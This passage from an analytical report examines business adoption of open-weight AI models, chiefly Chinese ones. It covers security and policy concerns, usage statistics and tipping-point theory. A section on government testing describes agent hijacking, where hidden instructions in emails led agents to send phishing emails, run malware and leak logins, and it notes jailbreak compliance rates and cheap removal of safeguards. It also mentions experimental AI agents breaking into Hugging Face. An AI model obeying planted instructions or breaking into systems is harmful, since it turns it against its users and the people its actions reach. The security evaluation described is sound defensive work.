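| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% | 24% | 27% |
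| Lack of specialised support | 22% | 16% | 17% |
| Performance not good enough | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| No major challenges | 12% | 21% | 9% |

Few developers complained about performance, which supports Mozilla's view that capability is not the main barrier. About a quarter cited concerns about security, privacy or compliance, although advocates of open-weight models present privacy as one of the models' strengths. These concerns may reflect the work of securing a self-hosted system, distrust of particular model makers, or both.

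However, compliance does not seem to be why developers abandon open models. Those who had abandoned them named cost and compliance about as often as current users did, but were more likely to name operational problems. The survey may still understate legal obstacles, because developers may never try a model that their firm's lawyers rule out at the start.

Licences matter mainly to firms that resell a model, but even a permissive one, such as DeepSeek's MIT licence, offers no warranty and excludes the developer's liability. Large closed developers commonly offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims, such as a copyright suit over the model's output. The MIT licence includes no such promise. A firm that downloads free weights can buy support from a host, and perhaps some legal cover, but that reduces the saving.

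Licence terms can also change from one release to the next. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, warns that Chinese developers have begun to require separate agreements from some large commercial users. It adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Neither change would normally affect a copy a firm already holds under an earlier licence, but a firm that counts on regular free upgrades could lose them.

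### Where a Chinese model runs

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some firms reject them for that reason alone. Part of the concern is where the data goes, which depends on who runs the model, not who trained it.

| Where the model runs | Who receives the firm's data | Who can change or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese developer's API | the developer | the developer |
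| An American host's servers | the host | the host |
| The firm's own servers | nobody else | the firm |

Using DeepSeek's API means sending data to a Chinese company, but running DeepSeek's weights in an American data centre does not, unless the surrounding software sends it there. Moving the model does not change what it learned in training, so a model that readily obeys malicious instructions or repeats propaganda will do so on any server until someone retrains it.

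### What government testers found

CAISI's evaluations concentrate on this second kind of risk. In September 2025, it published a comparison, on 19 public and private benchmarks, of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

The largest differences were in security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

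CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to read the findings with some care. However, CAISI's later reports include results that favour Chinese models.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the results apply to a firm that does the same. The testers placed agents in a simulated office with email, calendars and documents, and tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, none of which worked on GLM-5.2. They then used an automated system to search for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because the harder test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. Still,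 the results show that vulnerability to hijacking varies between Chinese models, so a firm should not assume DeepSeek's 2025 results apply to all of them.

In an official evaluation in November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber, software, science and mathematics tasks, and measured how often its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. This matters little to a firm that uses the model to sort invoices in English, but more to one that uses it to answer Chinese speakers' questions about history or politics.

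*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking skills. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 also completed the 32-step network attack, on which GLM-5.2 had stalled, in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks or the attack.

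Neither Kimi evaluation reports a hijacking test, so a firm that wants to let a Kimi model read incoming email would have to test for hijacking itself.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and developers of closed models also add filters around their models. Anyone with a model's weights can run it without such filters and retrain it to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

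The safeguards in open-weight models are uneven. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, saw no refusals from GLM-5.2 on its own cyber and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. GLM-5.2's results probably differ between the tests because it reacts more to openly harmful wording than to the task itself.

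Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and use it to target people, so the risk falls mainly on those people rather than on the firm that adopts the model. If the firm offers the model to the public, however, it must supply its own filters.

Strict safeguards can also block legitimate security work. When OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the filters in leading closed models misclassified the investigation as hacking and blocked analysis of the attack logs. According to the World Economic Forum article, Hugging Face's staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Security teams therefore have a reason to keep a capable open-weight model available, even if they prefer a closed one for everything else.

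### American law and policy

Private companies in the United States may generally use Chinese open-weight models. Zhou found no broad commercial ban as of mid-October 2026. The joint congressional report of 20 November says the models are already widely used, and its recommendations include building American alternatives and finding out which models are running.

In 2025, the government discussed going further with an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Such a rule would have made hosting unattractive even without a ban. In July 2026, a senior official had still not ruled out action, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

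Much of the industry objected. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter defending open weights, signed by Meta, Microsoft and others. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman also opposed a ban. Nvidia benefits when more companies run their own models, because those companies need chips. Brockman's position is more surprising, since OpenAI's main products compete with open-weight models.

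In August, the White House introduced a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models for testing before release. Axios reports that, under the unpublished text, the framework should not be read as restricting open models after their release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies the same week that they might extend the framework to open-weight models. Mozilla is right that the debate produced no ban, but its statement that Washington "declined" one makes the outcome sound more final than it was.

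US law already limits the government's use of some AI. AGORA, a database of AI legislation maintained by the research group ETO, summarises *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* as a ban on AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. The ban also covers companies on certain government lists or under foreign influence. According to the summary, the Defense Department had 30 days to remove such AI from its systems.

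Two proposals would extend these limits. According to Zhou, a section of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, and would stop the Defense Department from using their models or any model substantially derived from them. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would stop all federal agencies from buying software that relies on restricted Chinese models. Neither was law in mid-October. By then, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill and the Senate version had come out of committee.

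The rule on derived models could affect many American products. Harvey's legal model, for example, is built on Kimi K3, so the Defense Department probably could not buy it under the Senate's text. A software company that hopes to sell to the government may avoid Chinese models now so that it doesn't have to replace them later.

Other measures target the Chinese developers. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the company, but American firms such as Databricks still run its published models. In November, the bureau that administers export controls issued a rule against using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on advanced chips (BIS, 2026). The rule does not restrict the use of published weights, but it could slow the development of later Chinese models.

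### European rules

The European Union's AI Act does not ban models because of their country of origin. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It exempts developers from this requirement if they publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share them. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

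The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was below that threshold and GPT-5 was well above it. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open may not qualify for the exemption at any size, because their custom licences restrict some resellers. These duties fall on the developer, but they affect a European firm's choice because the firm has more to check when a model comes without documentation.

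### What adopters told Congress

The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports on a congressional investigation in which two committees took briefings and documents over seven months from the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies adopt Chinese models because of cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model offered what the market wanted at a competitive price.

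The committees examined only three companies, chosen because they were already using Chinese models, so the evidence cannot show why other firms refuse. The chairmen also favour action against Chinese AI, as the announcement's title shows. But they found that these companies chose the models for ordinary commercial reasons, which gives little support to the idea that such firms are careless about security. The finding also suggests that some would switch to an American open-weight model of similar quality and price. Amazon's Ergo, released 11 days after the report, gives these companies a stronger American option, although it still trails Kimi K3.1 Pro.

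## How much open-weight models are used

Published estimates of open-weight model adoption in 2026 range from about 4% to more than 70%, because they cover different customers and measure different things. A company that has adopted an open-weight model may use it for one small job or for most of its work with AI.

### What adoption can mean

Downloads are easy to count but are a poor measure of production use. A developer may download ten models to choose one, and automated software may fetch the same model every time it starts, while a bank may download a model once and run it for a year. Constellation Research notes that downloads and experiments had long shown developers' interest in open-weight models, but that it was harder to tell whether firms would come to rely on them. Counts of published projects are an even poorer measure. Open Source Initiative cites more than 5 million AI-related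 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020, but many may have no users.

Another measure is the share of firms that use at least one open-weight model. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway did so in June. In Sacra's *Anthropic Leads Multi-Model Enterprise Stacks*, Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the gateway company Kong, says that most enterprises run five or six models, usually including an open one, which implies a much higher share. Kong may have different customers, and Marietti may be counting trials that Vercel leaves out. In both estimates, a firm that sends one request in a thousand to an open-weight model counts the same as a firm that sends nearly all of them.

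Payment records have the same weakness. Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending on AI, publishes the share that pay for model-serving platforms. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) takes the August figures as a sign of "at least a minor shift" towards open-weight models, with Anthropic and OpenAI still dominant.

Token share comes closer to measuring the amount of use, but it doesn't show how many tasks a model performs. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5 because customers gave it long agent tasks. A model that needs twice as many tokens for the same job also counts twice as much. Agents account for most of the tokens. In April, requests that ended in a tool call made up 22% of requests and 59% of tokens,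 according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*.

Spend share gives more weight to the work customers pay most for. It also understates the use of cheap models. If a firm spends $8 on each of two identical jobs, then moves one to an open-weight model that does it for $1, its total spending falls from $16 to $9. The open-weight model now does half the work but accounts for 11% of the spending.

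A fifth possible measure is the share of high-stakes work, where a mistake is expensive, that is done with open-weight models. It would be the best indicator of how far firms trust them, but nobody measures it directly.

### Why token share and spend share differ

If open-weight models process a fraction q of all tokens, and a closed-model token costs k times as much on average, then:

spend share = q ÷ (q + k(1 − q))

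In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for 14% of the spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) calculates from these figures that closed-model tokens cost, on average, about 7.8 times as much as open-weight tokens. At that ratio, open-weight models would need to process 89% of all tokens to account for half the spending.

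The ratio changes with the models customers choose. Vercel's figures imply a ratio of about 10 in June and 6 in July. In June, very cheap DeepSeek models accounted for most open-weight use on the gateway. Then GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, came into substantial use, and the open-weight share of spending more than doubled in a month, to 8.6%. Vercel attributes the entire increase to the developers of those two models. DeepSeek's share of spending barely changed, although it had become the second-largest laboratory by volume.

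Use of closed models can also grow while their share falls. Total tokens on the gateway rose by 59% from June to July, while the open-weight share rose from 29% to 36%. Open-weight tokens therefore roughly doubled, and closed-model tokens grew by about 43%. Spending on closed models rose by about 30%.

### The three main series

Most of the evidence on token share comes from three gateways. Dates in the table are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

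| Series | Population | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, tokens | Teams building applications, more than 200,000 over the seven months to April | 7% in December 2025, 11% in April, 29% in June, 36% in July, 56% in August |
| Vercel, spending at list price | The same teams | under 4% from April to June, 8.6% in July, 14% in August |
| Databricks, tokens | Thousands of enterprises, counting only models that Databricks hosts | 7.3% in July, 30.9% in November |
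| OpenRouter, tokens | Developers and start-ups; the 2026 figures cover the ten largest laboratories | about 30% in late 2025, 40% in March, 60% in mid-June |

heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported on 19 October that open-weight models accounted for more than 70% of tokens on Vercel for the first time. If closed-model tokens still cost 7.8 times as much as open-weight ones, open-weight models would account for about 23% of spending.

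Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced a daily record of 62% on 22 August, which is easy to confuse with the month's average of 56%. Vercel also warns that it may revise the figures for earlier months. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) gives April's share as 13%, where Vercel had first published 11%, but a two-point revision makes little difference to a rise of this size.

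The OpenRouter figures for 2026 come from *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, a compilation of the gateway's daily token counts, which totaled about 6 trillion a day in June. The compilation classifies laboratories, rather than individual models, as open or proprietary. A closed model from a mostly open laboratory may count as open, and an open-weight model from Google or OpenAI may count as proprietary. The exact split is therefore uncertain, but a few misclassified models could not explain a swing of 20 points in three months unless one of them was very popular.

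All three series rise steeply, but their levels differ widely. In July, open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens on Vercel's gateway and 7.3% on Databricks'. Both companies' customers had access to the same models at about the same time, so most of the fivefold difference must come from who the customers are and what each company counts. Either figure alone would be a poor estimate of the open-weight share across American business.

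### Which work has moved

On Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek took share largely from Google. Between April and July, Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% to 11%, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. The change was concentrated in consumer applications such as personal assistants. Developers had been using Gemini Flash, Google's cheap closed model, for these applications, so to a large extent they were replacing it with a cheap open-weight model.

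Anthropic lost little business on the gateway. Kitson reports that it has taken at least 61% of spending there in every month since December 2025, including 64% in August, when open-weight models processed most of the tokens. Many of its customers who looked for savings found them within Anthropic's own range. Nine out of ten teams that had been using Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and more of them moved to Claude Opus 5, at about half the price per token, than to any other model.

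The best available evidence on high-stakes work comes from Vercel, which names coding agents, back-office agents and app generation as the uses in which mistakes have the worst consequences. Vercel found that Anthropic received at least 72% of June's spending in each, leaving 28% or less for all other developers, open and closed combined. In July, Anthropic's share of spending on coding agents was above 80%.

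These shares measure spending, so they understate how much open-weight models are used. In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending on coding. Some of DeepSeek's tokens may have been used for simple steps, such as searching through files, and some for writing code that people now depend on, but the gateway's records do not separate the two.

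Vercel's broader claim is that customers spend more per token when a wrong answer would do more harm. Its figures for back-office agents, which handle work such as finance and operations, support this in some months and contradict it in others. In April these agents accounted for 15% of tokens and 6% of spending, which made them much cheaper per token than average. In June they accounted for 5% of tokens and 14% of spending, and Vercel called them the most expensive kind of work on the gateway. The harm from a back-office mistake can hardly have changed that much in two months. A few large customers may have arrived, left or changed models, or Vercel may have sorted the work differently.

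### What the gateway figures leave out

Vercel's token and spend shares count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai as open-weight developers. They leave out Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the true open-weight share on the gateway is higher. Vercel calls the method conservative. The figure of one in eight enterprise customers does include those models. Classifying by developer also appears to count Kimi K3 as open-weight from its launch on 16 July, before Moonshot published the weights, which overstates the share by a smaller amount.

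Vercel counts these four because they serve their own models on its gateway. Much of the use it records therefore seems to come from customers who rent an open-weight model from its developer, as they would a closed one. These customers get the low price but not the control that comes with self-hosting, so a high token share on Vercel is weak evidence that firms are taking control of the models they use.

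Vercel calculates spending by applying the developer's published list price to every request, rather than using actual bills, partly because many teams connect their own accounts and pay the developer directly. If large customers negotiate discounts with Anthropic or OpenAI, the figures overstate closed developers' share of spending.

Databricks uses a broader definition of open-weight, which includes Llama, Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma. But its comparison of open-weight and proprietary models covers only models that Databricks hosts. It excludes requests that Databricks' gateway passes to outside suppliers, though the company's other usage charts include them. If a firm uses Claude through a separate contract with Anthropic, that use is missing from the proprietary side. The 30.9% open-weight share for November is therefore probably somewhat too high, even for Databricks' own customers.

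All three gateways miss large areas of use. They exclude people who pay for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and most companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Almost all of that use is of closed models. The gateways also miss firms that run open-weight models on their own hardware or buy directly from specialist hosts such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI.

Gateway data miss some very large volumes of use. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, reports that Fireworks serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models that customers have adapted. Vercel's whole gateway handles tens of trillions a month, so Fireworks may process as much in a day or two. Lambert considers adapted models only one part of Fireworks' business and expects its total to be well above 100 trillion tokens a day. That is hard to reconcile with Fireworks' claim earlier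 in the year that such models account for over 95% of its traffic, which would put the total at about 42 trillion. Lambert calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and regards such announcements by start-ups as marketing.

Gateway customers also change models unusually easily. On Vercel, they can switch by changing one line of code. Among thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in five changed at least a quarter of their model mix. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November, models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks. Firms with long contracts, security reviews or software built around one supplier cannot switch as fast. Gateway figures may therefore be an early sign of where other firms are heading, but they can also reverse quickly, as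 Google's did between April and July.

Vercel and Databricks both sell software for managing multiple AI models, so they profit when customers use many of them. Databricks also sells access to open-weight models that it hosts. Both companies therefore have a reason to publicise a shift towards open-weight models. This does not necessarily distort their counts, and Vercel has been just as ready to publish Anthropic's large share of spending. Their interests are more likely to affect which figure becomes the headline, since a token share of 56% attracts more attention than a spend share of 14%.

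### Evidence from outside the gateways

AT&T, one of the few large companies to give a figure for its own use, runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and aims to reach 70%. Other firms' shares are probably lower, since AT&T is better equipped than most, with its own model router and engineers, and drew attention because it moved early. Its share of tokens may also differ from its share of workloads. If AT&T moved its largest jobs first to save more money, open models could already be processing well over 40% of its tokens.

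Use is also spread unevenly. AT&T's 45 billion tokens a day would be less than 1% of what OpenRouter handled in June, and Fireworks processes nearly 900 times as many as AT&T on adapted models alone. Companies that build AI products use far more tokens than even very large companies in other industries. Any token share for the whole market will therefore mostly reflect use by those AI companies, and it could rise without many banks, hospitals or manufacturers changing supplier.

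By contrast, a frequently quoted estimate gives three providers 88% of American companies' use of language models through APIs. This matches the combined shares of enterprise spending on language models that the investment firm Menlo Ventures published in late 2025, with Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its estimate relies on what buyers report. Its earlier survey of more than 150 technical leaders, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), had already found spending concentrating on a few closed models.

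Menlo's 88% figure is nearly a year old, so it doesn't show how much firms use open-weight models now, but it is a useful starting point. When Menlo published it, open-weight models had only 7% of tokens on Vercel's gateway. In Menlo's data, other developers had 12% of the spending, and some of them sell closed models, so open-weight models probably had well under an eighth of American companies' API spending at the end of 2025.

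The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* reports a similar number, but for a different quantity. The 89% is a share of AI start-ups' revenue from all sources, including consumers, and it leaves out Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It still suggests that the start-ups that host open-weight models or build on them earn little compared with the two largest closed developers.

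The closed developers' revenues show the size of that difference. According to Patience, Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. The company reported about $17 billion in its securities filing of 2 November. OpenAI's annualised revenue was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion reported earlier. At $50 billion a year, it would be earning about $12.5 billion a quarter. (An annualised figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, though AI companies do not all calculate it the same way.) Together the two companies were earning nearly $30 billion a quarter.

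Nobody publishes a comparable total for open-weight models. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, host many of them but do not report their use separately. As a rough estimate, if Fireworks earned an average of ten cents per million tokens, which is within the range of DeepSeek's prices, 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $365 million a quarter, or roughly 2% of Anthropic's revenue. At fifty cents it would be 11%. Fireworks does not disclose its actual average price.

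Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the same three months that open-weight models went from under a third of Vercel's tokens to a clear majority, so demand for AI was evidently growing fast enough for both. Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 147% in the previous quarter. Cheaper rivals may have contributed to the slowdown, but their effect cannot be separated from that of Anthropic's own prices or a shortage of computing power using quarterly revenue alone. Patience argues that open-weight models can hold down closed developers' prices without winning much of the market. Some of their influence would then appear in closed developers' profits but not in any measure of share.

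### The likely share of the whole market

A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models account for between a fifth and a half of the tokens that businesses buy or process themselves in late 2026, excluding subscriptions to chatbots and coding tools.

The lower end of the range is the 20% that Open Source Initiative took from Mozilla's first edition in July. All three gateway series have risen since the spring, so the true share is unlikely to be below that now. Databricks' 30.9% is from November and covers established enterprises, though it leaves out some closed-model use. Vercel's 70% would be too high for the whole market, because its customers can switch models very easily. Open-weight models could have more than half the market only if firms that buy directly from closed developers were moving to them about as fast as gateway customers are, and the Databricks figures suggest they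 are not.

The upper limit is less certain than the lower one. If Fireworks and its competitors are as large as their announcements imply, much open-weight use never passes through a gateway, and open-weight models' share of tokens could already be above half. Most of these sources also focus on American customers. The share might be higher in a count that included Chinese companies, which have more reason to use Chinese models.

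Open-weight models' share of spending can be estimated from their share of tokens. The July estimate of 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue implies that closed-model tokens cost six times as much as open-weight ones, the same ratio as on Vercel's gateway that month. If the ratio is between six and eight, a fifth to a half of tokens corresponds to between 3% and 14% of spending. The top of that range matches Vercel's 14% for August, but Vercel's customers favour open-weight models more than most, so the share across all businesses is probably below 10%. The share of all spending on AI models would be lower still, because consumers' subscriptions go almost entirely to closed developers.

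## What a tipping point is and how it differs from fast growth

A product's share can rise quickly because people are still finding out about it, because it has become cheaper or better, or because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Any of these causes can produce a steep rise like that of the gateways' token shares in 2026, but only growth that makes the product more attractive can lead to a tipping point. The cause also affects where the growth will stop and whether a setback would undo it.

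### What the term means

The oldest use of "tipping point" that van Nes (2016) found is in studies of racial segregation, where it described the conditions that led white residents to leave neighbourhoods in American cities rapidly in the 1950s. The game theorist Thomas Schelling later modelled how this could happen. As The New Republic's *Situationism* explains, the white residents with the lowest thresholds leave first and more members of the minority move in, which prompts residents with slightly higher thresholds to leave, and so on.

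The term became much more popular after 2000, and researchers now disagree about how strictly to define it. Van Nes prefers the original, loose meaning, in which a system passes some threshold and runaway change carries it into a new state. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, require three properties: feedback that amplifies change, a threshold at which a small cause has a large effect, and persistence, which makes the change hard to reverse. They would call a change that lacks even one of these an important transition, but not a tipping point in the strict sense.

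The strict definition is more useful for adoption because firms and governments planning around a change need to know whether it will last. Under this definition, a tipping point is the level beyond which adoption leads to more adoption, without further outside change, until it settles at a much higher share. A product whose share rises only while its price keeps falling has not passed a tipping point, however fast it grows.

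A plausible story about feedback is not enough to show that a tipping point exists. The economist William Easterly tested the original example, the racial tipping point, and ended up doubting it. In VoxEU's *The Tipping Point*, he says tipping may be real in other settings but advises readers to "think twice and check for evidence".

### S-shaped diffusion

Most successful new products spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new customers. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, explained this with a model in which the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. If F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have bought so far, the model is:

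growth in F per year = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

Here p measures how readily people buy on their own initiative, and q measures how much they imitate earlier buyers. The last factor, 1 − F, is the fraction of people who have not yet bought. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well.

For example, if p is 0.03 and q is 0.4, the product reaches 4% of its eventual buyers after one year, 16% after three, 46% after six, 77% after nine and 92% after twelve. Growth is fastest at about six years. p and q stay the same throughout, though someone who saw only the first six years might think something in the market had changed.

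Imitation is a kind of feedback, but in this model it affects only how fast the product spreads, and everyone always ends up using it. Without any imitation (q = 0), the product would still reach everyone, though it would take 23 years to reach half of them. If half the users gave it up after six years, the share of people using it would fall to 23%, its level about two years earlier, and then climb again along the same curve.

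*Diffusion of New Products* reports that this pattern has repeated across many products, services and countries. We should therefore expect accelerating growth from an ordinary successful product, so such growth is weak evidence of tipping.

### Thresholds

Feedback can also determine whether a product spreads at all. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people make them. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a riot, in which each person is less likely to be arrested when more people take part, but he also applies the idea to strikes, voting and new products.

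Imagine 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have joined.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but nobody else joins after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends there. The number of rioters falls from 100 to one, even though the crowd is otherwise identical.

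The general rule is that if a proportion r(t) of the crowd has joined by one moment, the proportion at the next moment is:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

In this equation, F(x) is the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

Such jumps also occur with less artificial sets of thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution, keeping the average threshold at 25 while increasing the standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

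Chance can matter as much as preferences. If a city's population has evenly spread thresholds and crowds of 100 form at random, 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% will contain exactly one person willing to start but nobody with a threshold of 1, who would join a lone rioter. About half of the crowds will therefore have at most one rioter, even though all the crowds come from the same population. For a new product, this means that neither a failed launch nor a runaway success proves how keen most customers were at the start.

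Schelling published a general account of such models the same year in his book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's main finding was that the same preferences can support more than one stable outcome, while Granovetter asked which outcome a group would reach if it started with no participants. In the simple version of Granovetter's model, nobody leaves after joining, so it can explain how a cascade starts but not whether it would reverse.

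### Network effects and lock-in

In markets, the feedback often comes from network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed these effects in 1985. They can be direct, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people have one, or indirect, as when a computer with many users attracts more software. Buyers therefore care about how many others will use a product, and the same product can succeed or fail depending on whether people expect it to succeed.

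In W. Brian Arthur's 1989 model of competing technologies, the order in which customers arrive can decide which technology wins, and the winner may be the worse one. Customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each technology also improves as more people adopt it. Suppose every adopter makes a technology one point more valuable, and B's natural customers prefer B by ten points. Once A leads by more than ten customers, even B's natural customers choose A and its lead can only grow, which Arthur called lock-in.

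Abrams and colleagues describe several feedbacks in the market for electric cars. More electric cars increase demand for charging stations, and more charging stations make the cars practical for more people. Higher sales also reduce the cost of batteries. A falling price can be part of the feedback if adoption causes it, but is an outside influence if it would have happened anyway.

### A small model of feedback

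A single equation can show when feedback is strong enough for tipping. Let s be the share of customers who use a product, a its own advantage over the alternative (such as a lower price or better quality), and b the strength of the feedback. Then:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bs)))

The product's total appeal is a + bs, so it rises as more people use the product. Customers' tastes differ, and the right-hand side is the share who would choose the product at that appeal. The market is at rest when this share equals the share who already use it. The equation simplifies the approach that economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf used in 2001 to formalise Schelling's and Granovetter's ideas.

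Without feedback (b = 0), improving a from −0.25 to 0.25 raises the share from 44% to 56%. With b = 3, the same half-point improvement, from −1.75 to −1.25, raises the share from 30% to 70%. The feedback makes the response much steeper, but feedback alone does not create a tipping point, because the share still rises smoothly and returns to 30% if the improvement is undone.

The dividing line is b = 4. Abrams and colleagues explain this using loop gain, the amount of further change that one unit of change produces after one trip around the feedback loop. A change dies out if the gain is below 1, because each round is smaller than the last, and grows if the gain is above 1. In this model the gain is b × s × (1 − s), which is largest at a share of 50%, where it equals b ÷ 4. It can therefore exceed 1 only if b is above 4.

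With b = 6 and a = −3, the market can settle at a share of about 7% or about 93%. It is also balanced at 50%, but the gain there is 1.5, so any small disturbance grows. A product that starts at 45% will shrink to about 7%, and one that starts at 55% will grow to about 93%. Two markets with the same product, price and customers could end up at opposite extremes because their histories differed.

This simple version has only two options. Brock and Durlauf later found that the conditions for several stable outcomes become harder to meet as the number of options increases. A market with many competing products would therefore need stronger feedback to tip.

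### Hysteresis

The table shows where the share settles at different values of a, with b still at 6. One column is for a product improving from a weak position, and the other is for an already popular product getting worse.

| Product's own advantage (a) | Share when rising from a low level | Share when falling from a high level |
|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 4% | 4% |
| −3.3 | 5% | 88% |
| −3.0 | 7% | 93% |
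| −2.7 | 12% | 95% |
| −2.5 | 96% | 96% |

As the product improves, its share rises slowly to about 21%. When a passes −2.58, the low stable share disappears and the product's share jumps to about 96%. If the product then gets worse, its share declines slowly to about 79% and collapses to about 4% only when a drops below −3.42, rather than at −2.58.

If a price cut raises *a* from −2.7 to −2.5, the share climbs from 12% to 96%. If the seller reverses the cut, the share falls only to 95%, because the product now has enough users to remain attractive at the old price. To bring back the low share, *a* would have to fall by more than four times the amount the price cut raised it. This effect, in which undoing the original cause does not bring back the old state, is called hysteresis. Abrams and colleagues give the example of water, which can stay liquid when cooled below 0 °C, although ice melts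 at 0 °C.

Such a market can tip in two ways. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Tipping Points*, call it a contextual tip when a gradual change in one variable causes a jump in another, as when a better price causes a jump in share. In a direct tip, a gradual change in a variable leads to a later jump in the same variable. At a = −3, for example, a seller could give the product away until slightly more than half of customers used it, and its share would then rise to 93% without further giveaways.

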